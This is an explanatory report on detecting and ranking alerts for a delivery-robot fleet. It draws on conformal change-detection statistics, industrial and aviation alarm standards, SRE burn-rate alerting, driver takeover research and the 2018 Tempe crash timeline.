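Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the test has a lifetime limit if all the shares add up to one unit, and an average-run-length guarantee if each new gambler receives a full unit, as in CUSUM. They prove that older conformal tests' delays can grow in proportion to the healthy period, and that restarting reduces this to logarithmic growth, which no detector can improve on for late changes. In their simulations, the restarted test was up to about 350 times faster. The proofs assume independent observations and a single change from one fixed distribution to another.

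Older conformal tests also become less sensitive to lasting changes, because they add each new observation to the set used for ranking. As slow trips accumulate in that set, further slow trips start to look ordinary, just as they do with a moving baseline. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids this by ranking every new observation against a fixed reference set.

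If the trips in a fixed reference set happened to be slightly quick, ordinary trips will consistently look slow, and a gambler can profit from that error although nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues found that false alarms rose well above the intended rate, especially with small reference sets. They tax every bet enough to cancel any profit from a plausible sampling error.

Liu and colleagues combined this tax with shared wealth. In one simulation, the average score jumped by one standard deviation. The older method, by Shaer and colleagues, typically took 24 observations to detect an immediate jump, but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 healthy observations. For the later jump, the new method detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the older one needed 245. Liu and colleagues also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty through 8,000 clean photographs followed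 by badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the new method typically detected the change after 51 corrupted images, and the older one after 245.

In these experiments, the false alarm rate stayed below the intended 5%, except in some image tests, where the standard conformal test reached 10%. Those image tests used only ten random seeds, so one unlucky sequence of photographs could account for the higher rate.

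The new method has no settings to tune beyond its error limits, but its computing time and memory grow roughly with the square of the number of observations. Liu and colleagues report timings for up to 12,000 observations, which is eight months of deliveries for a single robot but little more than a day of deliveries for the fleet.

### Correlated data and poor reference sets

Rain breaks exchangeability. If it makes trips rank around 0.9 for an afternoon, the bet above multiplies wealth by 1.4 with each trip, and wealth reaches 100 after 14 trips. At 1,000 deliveries an hour, a monitor on the whole fleet would send an alert within a minute. The alert would be correct in the sense that the order of the trips matters, but no robot would need repair. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time are often correlated like this, and that researchers have developed extensions for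 some such cases.

The test by Timans and colleagues allows correlation, but its guarantee covers only periods when the expected failure rate, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the limit. If the company sets the limit at 2% and rain raises the rate to 6%, an alert doesn't count as a false alarm. Raising the limit to 6% to allow for rain would prevent the test from detecting the fleet's slide from 2% to 3%. It is better to test residuals from a prediction that accounts for the weather.

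The main theorem in early versions of the WATCH paper left out a condition on how observations depend on each other. Each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap when they used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and they now give a counterexample with three observations. The test that WATCH uses meets the condition, so the experiments are unaffected.

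A reference set can be too small or come from the wrong conditions. The tax that Shaer and colleagues introduced deals with small sets, but it also hides small changes. With 1,000 reference trips and 95% confidence, it cancels any profit from an average rank within about 0.04 of the normal 0.5. A lasting slowdown that moves the average rank to 0.53 could therefore go undetected indefinitely, and detecting it would take more than 2,000 reference trips. The false-alarm limit also applies only if the reference set's sampling error is within the expected range. With a 5% limit and a 5% chance that the error is larger, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

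In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) replace the tax with an exact calculation of how each rank depends on the earlier ones. Suppose there is only one reference trip. The first new trip is equally likely to be faster or slower than it. If the new trip is faster, the reference trip was probably a slow one, and the chance that the next trip also beats it rises to two thirds. Bets that use these corrected odds are fair on average over all possible reference sets. Kuang and Xia report better detection than the method of Shaer and colleagues on simulated and real data, and they prove that a reference set of fixed size limits the power of every detector that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution.

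These corrections don't help if the reference data come from the wrong conditions, such as a different season. If many of the reference trips came from a faulty robot, similar faults will look normal.

### Watching 200 robots at once

A 1% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to a single monitor. With 200 independent monitors that each have exactly a 1% chance, the probability that at least one ever raises a false alarm is about 87%. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee also covers each of the cut-offs they monitor over time, but not all of them together.

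The simplest correction is to divide the 1% by the number of robots, which raises the alert level from a wealth of 100 to 20,000. This limits the fleet's lifetime probability of a false alarm to 1%, even if the robots' failures are correlated. Because wealth grows exponentially, the delay for a robot whose camera is loose from the start rises only from about 10 deliveries to about 20.

A company that can accept some false alarms may prefer to limit the share of alerts that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as the share of investigation effort that is wasted. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts with a p-value for each robot, which is the probability that a healthy robot would produce a result at least as unusual. To limit the rate to 10%, the company sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and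 compares the first with 0.1 × 1/200, the second with 0.1 × 2/200, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that robot and all those before it.

| Position | Limit | Robot's p-value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | No |

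If none of the remaining robots is within its limit, the procedure flags four. Dividing the 10% equally among the robots would flag only the first. In a demonstration on space shuttle data with a 20% target, Hennhöfer and colleagues found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the flagged observations were false alarms.

The procedure needs a large reference set when the p-values come from conformal ranks. With *n* reference observations, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so a single faulty robot's p-value can't reach the first limit of 0.0005 with fewer than 1,999 observations.

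The procedure is also designed for one batch of tests. When all 200 robots are healthy, every alert is false, and a 10% target allows false alerts on up to one such day in ten. If the procedure runs every evening, it could therefore produce false alarms on about 36 days a year. Versions for continuous testing exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that these versions detect less because they must judge each result before later ones arrive.

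## Ranking alerts by how serious and urgent they are

A monitor that raises few false alarms can still send more alerts than an operator can use. The delivery fleet normally has 200 real failures a day. If each one produced an alert, the operator would get one every three minutes over a ten-hour day, often about a parcel already on its way back to the depot.

Refineries and chemical plants try to prevent this by restricting what counts as an alarm. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. It draws on the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The latest edition of that guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), separates alarms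 from "alerts", "events" and "prompts", so "alert" has a narrower meaning there than in aviation or software.

Engineers adding an alarm should be able to name the response they expect from the operator. Nobody can do much about a single failed delivery, so it belongs in a log, which people consult when they investigate a problem. A robot that fails three times as often as usual needs a technician, so it warrants an alert.

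The threshold for an alert is slightly lower in aviation. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reserves alerts for conditions the crew needs to know about, even if no action follows. A sensor failure qualifies if the aircraft has no other sensor of that kind, but may not if it has several.

### Severity, time and confidence

An alert's rank depends mainly on how bad the outcome will be if nobody acts, and on how long there is to act. EEMUA covers both in its appendix on setting priorities, where one of the example methods is a matrix. The delivery company's matrix might look like this:

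| If nobody acts | Minutes to act | Hours to act | Days to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could be hurt | High | High | Medium |
| The company loses a robot or many parcels | High | Medium | Low |
| A few parcels arrive late | Low | Low | Log only |

An alert's rank has to reflect both how serious the problem is and how soon it will cause harm. Ranking by severity alone would put a brake that will wear out next month ahead of a robot sitting in rising floodwater, while ranking by time alone would put a parcel that will be late in five minutes ahead of a brake that will fail this afternoon. Urgency also depends on how much time is left after the fault is detected. If a fault becomes dangerous in ten minutes and the monitor takes four to detect it, the operator has six minutes to respond.

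Confidence in the detection is a third consideration, and there are arguments for and against ranking an uncertain but grave alert high. Multiplying the harm by its probability favours a high rank. If the company considers an injury 1,000 times as bad as a lost parcel, a 5% chance of an injury counts as much as 50 lost parcels. Engineers on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998, also leaned towards caution. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that an unexpected device reset might count as urgent early in a mission, when nobody fully understands its consequences, and rank lower later.

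The argument against this is that false alerts at the top level make operators take that level less seriously. The FAA guidance warns that a crew used to false alerts may ignore a real one. The risk depends on how often the alert comes. If a brake alert is right one time in twenty and comes once a month, the operator makes 19 needless checks for each real fault, spread over a year and a half. If it comes ten times a day, nine or ten of those alerts are false on a typical day.

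The two positions partly concern different kinds of uncertainty. In the Deep Space 1 example, the reset has certainly happened and only its consequences are unclear. Ranking it high produces a few extra alerts until engineers understand it and lower its rank. An unreliable detector, by contrast, keeps producing false alerts no matter how often people check them.

A quick automatic test can sometimes show whether a suspected fault is real. A robot with a suspected brake fault could stop, test its brakes and then either carry on or call for help. This delays the delivery by a few minutes, but the operator sees only the alerts that the test confirms.

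### Aviation's three levels

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, which took effect in January 2011, sets the legal requirements for alerts in airliners. It ranks alerts in three levels by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond.

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
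| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

Separating awareness from response is useful because some conditions should change a pilot's plans before they require any action. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, while advisories usually need only one. Advisories can't be green because green normally indicates that all is well.

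The FAA guidance ranks some warnings above others, such as those for wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and flying too close to the ground. A general warning light would force pilots to look elsewhere for the cause, so each of these conditions should have its own voice message or tone and its own display in each pilot's main field of view.

When several audible alerts occur together, the system should normally play them one at a time and let each finish. A more urgent alert interrupts if waiting would delay the crew's response, and the interrupted alert may repeat afterwards if its cause is still present. An alert's level can also rise depending on the phase of flight. The delivery company could copy this by treating worn tyres as an advisory on level pavement and a caution before a steep hill.

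### The process industry's targets and what plants measured

The process industry's reference works, unlike aviation's rules, set targets for the number of alarms and the mix of priorities. The target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator. The IChemE Safety Centre reasons that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Under the two standards, a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

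The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a professional body for the energy industry, compares the EEMUA targets with actual rates:

| | Target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
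| Standing alarms (still active) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The mix of priorities was also far from the target. In all four sectors, only 25% of alarms had low priority, while 40% had medium and 35% had high. At the target rate and mix, an operator would get about seven high-priority alarms a day. With the petrochemical figures, the operator would get 525, or about one every three minutes. The Energy Institute also describes the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

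The figures for the four sectors are rough. They come from Matrikon, a supplier of alarm-management software, and the note does not explain how the company chose the plants. The daily and ten-minute averages don't quite agree. The priority mix is identical in all four sectors, which suggests that it is a single overall estimate. But most of the rates are at least five times the target, so small errors would not change the conclusion.

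The percentages can also be misleading without the totals. A plant with 50 high-priority alarms a day could reduce their share to 5% by adding low-priority alarms until it had 1,000 alarms in total, but the extra alarms would make the operators' job harder.

These targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Applied directly to the delivery fleet, they would allow one operator 60 alerts in a ten-hour day, three of them high priority. With 200 robots, that is less than one alert per robot every three days.

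### Deep Space 1's four tones

Deep Space 1's beacon experiment tested a much simpler scheme, in which the probe assessed its own condition and sent one of four radio tones. Ground staff traditionally used large antennas, which many missions had to share, to contact a probe daily or several times a week, and most of the data they analysed showed nothing wrong. A smaller antenna could detect the tones. The table combines the project's definitions with example contact times from JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*.

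| Tone | Example | Full contact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything works as expected | No |
| Interesting | A device has reset itself to clear a passing error | When convenient, perhaps within a month |
| Important | The memory is nearly full | By a deadline, perhaps within a week |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the probe cannot recover | Immediately |

Silence, the fifth possibility, could mean that the beacon was off, that the probe was not pointing at Earth, or that a fault had prevented transmission. Sherwood and colleagues advise interpreting it using earlier tones and the time since the last one. They also describe a proposal for a space telescope that would send a tone only when it needed help. This design would be simpler to build, but silence could then mean either that the telescope was fine or that it was too badly damaged to transmit. A regular "nominal"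 tone, like a heartbeat signal, avoids much of this ambiguity.

The signalling mostly worked. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues report in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* that in January 1999 the ground station took about five minutes to detect all four tones, which the probe sent on command. In three tests in April, the probe's beacon software set the tone, and the engineer running the detector did not know which one to expect. The detector found the "interesting" tone each time. Wind, wrongly predicted radio frequencies and a navigation task that overran caused problems in other tests.

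These tests provide little evidence about whether the probe could rank its own problems. The probe carried software to send the urgent tone after a fault it could not correct, but the team never enabled that software.

The team found it harder to set the limits for an unusual reading than to send tones. When they first switched on the software that summarised the probe's condition, several measurements went out of range because the team had set many limits in engineering units, while the software stored much of the data as raw numbers. Later, temperatures fell below their limits as the probe moved away from the Sun. Planned turns to take navigation pictures also caused false alarms. The software already had separate limits for manoeuvres, so the team widened the definition of a manoeuvre to include these turns.

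The software could apply different limits to each activity, but the engineers who supplied the limits generally gave one set for all activities. DeCoste and colleagues warn that limits wide enough for the worst case can hide problems.

By one estimate, tones could replace half of the probe's weekly eight-hour contacts and all of its four-hour status checks. This would cut antenna time from 48 hours to 18 in every four weeks and save $18,248. The savings are a projection because the mission did not rely on the beacon during its main phase.

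### Page, ticket or log

Software companies often rank alerts by where they send them. Google sends an alert to a pager, to email, or to a work queue as a ticket. *Google SRE Book*, a set of reading notes on the company's guide, describes a similar scale: an alert for immediate action, a ticket for action that can wait, and a log entry for later diagnosis.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* turns this into arithmetic. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The failures that the target allows are the error budget, and the burn rate measures how fast the service is using it up:

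**burn rate = actual failure rate ÷ allowed failure rate**

The budget lasts exactly 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. As a starting point, Google recommends paging someone when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. For a service that runs all day and night, these thresholds correspond to burn rates of 14.4 (2% × 720 hours ÷ 1 hour), 6 and 1, respectively.

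If the delivery company allows 2.5% of deliveries to fail, its budget is 7,500 failures out of 300,000 deliveries in 30 days. The robots work only 300 hours in that time, so the two page rules have lower burn rates, 6 and 2.5, for the same shares of the budget.

| Working time | Failures that trigger an alert | Usual failures, at 2% | Failures at 3% | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | 20 | 30 | Page |
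| 6 hours | 375 | 120 | 180 | Page |
| 3 days | 750 | 600 | 900 | Ticket |

If a bad software update makes 20% of deliveries fail, the operator gets a page after about 43 minutes. If the failure rate jumps to 3%, staff get a ticket after a day and a half, and nobody gets a page.

An alert based on the last hour can continue long after the problem ends, so Google also requires the failure rate to be high over a window one-twelfth as long. The alert then stops about five minutes after the failures do.

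Burn rates work badly with few observations. A single robot has a monthly budget of 37.5 failures, so one failure uses more than 2% of it. If the company applied the one-hour rule to each robot, every failed delivery would trigger a page. Very lenient targets cause the opposite problem. With a target of 90%, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the one-hour rule would never trigger a page.

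The calculation also counts every failure equally. A robot injuring someone uses the same amount of the budget as a robot going to the wrong door, so dangerous faults need a separate rule.

### Reducing a flood

Ranking helps least when one fault sets off hundreds of alarms, as happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how a severe electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning. Staff shut down several units but kept one running. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped into a system for burning off waste gas, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded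 about five hours after the trouble began.

HSE found that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process and that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Its guidance sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. This was 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Even if only 5% of the alarms had been high priority, the operators would have had about 14 of those to deal with, so better ranking alone would not have been enough.

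Engineers can reduce the number of alerts in several ways, but each can hide a real one:

| Method | In the delivery fleet | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by cause | A network fault silences 60 robots, and the operator gets one alert | One of the 60 has also hit a car |
| Suppressing consequences | While a robot has a flat tyre, the monitor holds back alerts about slow trips | The motor is failing too |
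| Delay | An alert comes only after a robot has been stuck for five minutes | A robot that gets stuck for four minutes at a time, all day |
| Deadband | A motor alert starts at 80°C and clears only below 75°C | The motor cools to 76°C, then climbs to 95°C without a new alert |
| Shelving | The operator hides a faulty lid sensor's alerts for two hours | Someone opens the lid and takes the parcel |

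Google gives an example of why delaying alerts can be dangerous. A service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, but the alert fires only after ten continuous minutes of trouble. The alert therefore never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

The FAA expects manufacturers to show by analysis and tests that delaying or inhibiting an alert does not harm safety. If pilots inhibit an alert themselves, the system must clearly indicate this until the inhibition ends. In a control room, a shelved alarm disappears from the list and does not sound again until it is unshelved, so the IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes controls such as a time limit.

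Operators may resort to unsafe ways of quietening alarms if they have no safe way to do it. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), describes the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma. Both the day and night drillers had switched off the entire alarm system, probably because of how many non-critical alarms it produced. It would have produced numerous such alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout.

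It is better to remove unnecessary alarms at the source, starting with the most frequent. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of alarms that were permanently on fell from 30 to eight, but the average alarm rate fell by only 26%, from one a minute to about seven every ten minutes, which is still seven times the target.

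### Ranking four alerts from the fleet

Suppose the delivery company's operator receives four findings at once: one robot is taking twice its usual distance to stop, another has sent nothing for two minutes, the fleet's failure rate has reached 3%, and one robot is using last month's map. For each finding, the company first identifies the response, then judges the harm, the time available and its confidence, and looks up the rank in its matrix.

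| Finding | Response | If nobody acts | Time to act | Confidence | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fault | Stop the robot and send a technician | Someone could be hurt | Minutes | Fairly high | High: page |
| Silent robot | Find out where it is | The company could lose a robot | Probably hours | Low | Medium: check soon |
| Slide to 3% | Find the cause | 100 extra failures a day | Days | High | Low: ticket |
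| Outdated map | None, if it updates overnight | A few late parcels | Days | Certain | Log only |

The brake fault comes first, and the robot should stop without waiting for the operator to read the alert.

The silent robot is the hardest to rank because the operator doesn't know what has happened to it, but its last known position helps. If it was entering a tunnel, the monitor can wait until the robot should have come out. If it was crossing a tram line, someone could be hurt within minutes, so it should rank alongside the brake fault. Elsewhere, its rank should rise the longer it stays silent.

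The slide affects far more parcels than the other three, but an hour's delay in responding affects only about ten of them, while a week's delay affects 700. The ticket therefore needs a deadline, or more urgent work could keep it at the bottom of the queue indefinitely.

The outdated map needs no alert as long as the robot can download a new one by itself. If the download fails several nights in a row, someone has to repair it, and the log entry should become a ticket. The map could also be connected to the slide. If the log shows many robots have missed the update, and the extra failures are concentrated among them, the company should group the two findings under one cause and give the map the same rank as the slide.

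## Getting an alert to a person in time to act

A correctly ranked alert can still reach the operator too late. The time budget is the time between a fault and the harm it causes. In that time, the monitor has to detect the fault, the network has to deliver the alert, and the operator has to notice it, understand it and act.

Suppose a delivery robot stops on a tram line two minutes before the next tram:

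| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The monitor confirms that the robot is stuck | 30 seconds |
| Deliver | The alert crosses the network | Under 1 second |
| Notice | The operator looks up from another screen | 10 seconds |
| Understand | The operator opens the robot's camera view and finds the cause | 30 seconds |
| Act | The operator orders the robot to reverse, and it clears the line | 25 seconds |

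These steps take about 95 seconds, which leaves 25 seconds before the tram arrives. If the operator first spends two minutes finishing a job with another robot, the tram will arrive before the steps are complete.

Delivering the alert is usually the shortest step, at least on Earth. In 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays that range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that answered. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for staff who only give advice. A clearer alert might save ten seconds for the robot on the tram line, while halving the network delay would save a fraction of a second.

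### How long drivers take to take over

The best measurements of the last three steps come from research on partly automated cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or uses a phone while the car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, perhaps because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. The researchers measure the time until the volunteer first brakes, steers or presses a button.

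*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from automation, with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry, so a long takeover time does not prove that a driver could not have responded faster.

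Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
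| A request to take over, instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The gain from a single earlier takeover suggests that operators should practise responding to alerts before they face a real one.

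Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which older drivers who were reading when the request came took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. If these drivers' times followed a log-normal distribution, which has that shape, about one in twelve would have needed more than seven seconds, which is how long researchers often allow for a takeover. However, the situation wasn't urgent, and the drivers might have been quicker with a collision approaching.

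Touching the controls is also only the start of a safe response. Liang and colleagues therefore propose this rule:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer**

The buffer after takeover gives the driver time to steady the car and avoid the hazard. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the buffer was about 6 seconds. The reviewed recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers used different tests of success. One study judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

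Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. The car's detection range also limits how early a request can come. At 120 kilometres an hour, giving the driver seven seconds means issuing the request 233 metres before the hazard, so the car must detect the hazard from at least that far away.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, which took just 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were probably test staff whose job was to watch the road. A remote operator who is looking at another robot is in a worse position than the test staff or the drivers in the studies, because the operator has to find the right camera view and work out where the robot is before acting. The times measured in drivers are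 best treated as a minimum for remote operators.

### What to put in an alert

Operators can save time on understanding if the alert contains what they would otherwise have to look up. For the robot on the tram line, the company could replace a vague message with a useful one:

| What the operator needs | Vague alert | Useful alert |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Mobility fault, robot 112 | Robot 112 has stopped on the tram line in Station Road with a jammed wheel |
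| What the system has already done | Nothing | It has tried to reverse twice and turned on its warning lights |
| What the person must decide | Nothing | Whether to ask tram control to hold the next tram |
| By when | Nothing | 14:32, when the tram is due |

Listing the remedies that have already failed stops the operator from wasting time on them. The alert should give the deadline as a clock time, because "two minutes left" becomes wrong if the alert waits in a queue. Including the camera image that triggered the alert also helps, as does stating what the robot will do if nobody replies.

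A narrow question is quicker to answer than a request to take control. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote staff give only information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Zoox, a robotaxi company, replied to the same inquiry that its staff can monitor what the vehicle's sensors detect, including sound, and what the vehicle plans to do. A person who can see the vehicle's plan may only have to approve or correct it.

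This arrangement still depends on the remote assistant giving good advice. The senator's report describes a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the robotaxi incorrect information.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 involves a dangerous event, such as a robot rolling into traffic. The monitor detects 99% of these events and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe deliveries. In 10,000 deliveries, it will produce on average:

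- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alerts
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false alarms

The share of alerts that are true is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99), or just under 1%. The fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day, so the operator would get about 101 alerts daily, of which about 100 would be false and one would be a real danger. Checking them all at two minutes each would take almost three and a half hours.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous event, only about 1% of its alerts would be true. Reducing false alarms helps far more, and one way to do this is to require a second, independent sensor to confirm the danger. If that sensor has the same error rates, false alarms fall from 100 to one and about half of the alerts are true, but the monitor misses about 2% of dangerous events instead of 1%.

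Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on 31 days of alarms in five intensive care units with 77 beds. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or one about every eight minutes, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. Becoming less responsive under such a load is called alarm fatigue.

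### How false alarms change what people do

Researchers distinguish between compliance, the willingness to respond to a warning, and reliance, the willingness to assume that all is well when there is no warning. A warning system can strengthen or weaken either, and an operator can lose one and keep the other. For example, an operator might ignore a robot's alerts but still not check the robot when it is silent.

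In *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002), an experimental study of collision warnings, false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Trust fell even more when the system failed to warn them. But drivers who trusted the system too much were also significantly slower to respond when it gave no warning of a collision.

People sometimes keep following a bad warning system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier experiments in which people depended less on an automated aid as it became less reliable. But when its reliability was below about 75%, some still followed its advice even though they would have done better to ignore it.

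The reason for a false alarm also matters. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. Every driver met 17 events, of which five required action to avoid a crash. The other 12 were ordinary situations, such as a vehicle parking ahead, that needed no response. The drivers were divided at random into four groups of 16:

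| Warning system | Alarms | Share that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The five critical events only | 100% |
| Unnecessary alarms | All 17 events | 29% |
| False alarms | The five critical events, plus random alarms | 29% |
| None | None | None |

The second and third systems were equally inaccurate by the usual count, but random false alarms reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms, whose cause the driver could see, fostered both in later events. Lees and Lee suggest that such alarms help people learn how the system works. A driver who hears a warning as a car pulls in ahead learns that the system has detected the car, even if there was no danger.

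This is good evidence against treating all false alarms alike, but it doesn't show that operators will tolerate any number of them. Each group was small, and nobody used the system for months. Lees and Lee warn that frequent unnecessary alarms may annoy drivers. An explanation also doesn't shorten the three and a half hours a day that the delivery operator would spend on 101 alerts. It makes sense for the company to attach the camera image to each alert, so that the operator can see when a plastic bag set it off, and also to reduce the number of these alerts.

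### Complacency when alerts are rare

When alerts are rare, an operator may stop checking the system, because after watching it work well for weeks they expect it to keep working. Researchers call this automation complacency.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on whether people notice a decline that produces no alert. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

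Tan and colleagues calculated how large a decline had to be for a participant to have an even chance of reporting it. After 100 screens, it had to be 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They interpret this difference as a sign that people dismiss early errors as chance if the aid has been reliable.

Their model also gives the chance that a typical participant reported a failure within 100 screens, and these figures complicate the picture:

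| Actual decline | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People using the better aid missed more of the small declines but made far fewer false reports. Their judgement was arguably better overall, and they wanted more evidence before reporting a decline. A 5-point decline from 90% should also be easier to notice than one from 75%, because it increases errors by half rather than by a fifth.

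Either way, people in this experiment needed dozens of observations to notice a moderate decline, even though they were looking for one. Tan and colleagues recommend that displays show trends and summaries of past performance, so that operators can connect scattered errors. For the delivery fleet, the display could chart each robot's failures over the past month next to its latest alert.

### The Tempe crash

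On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

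| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
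| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

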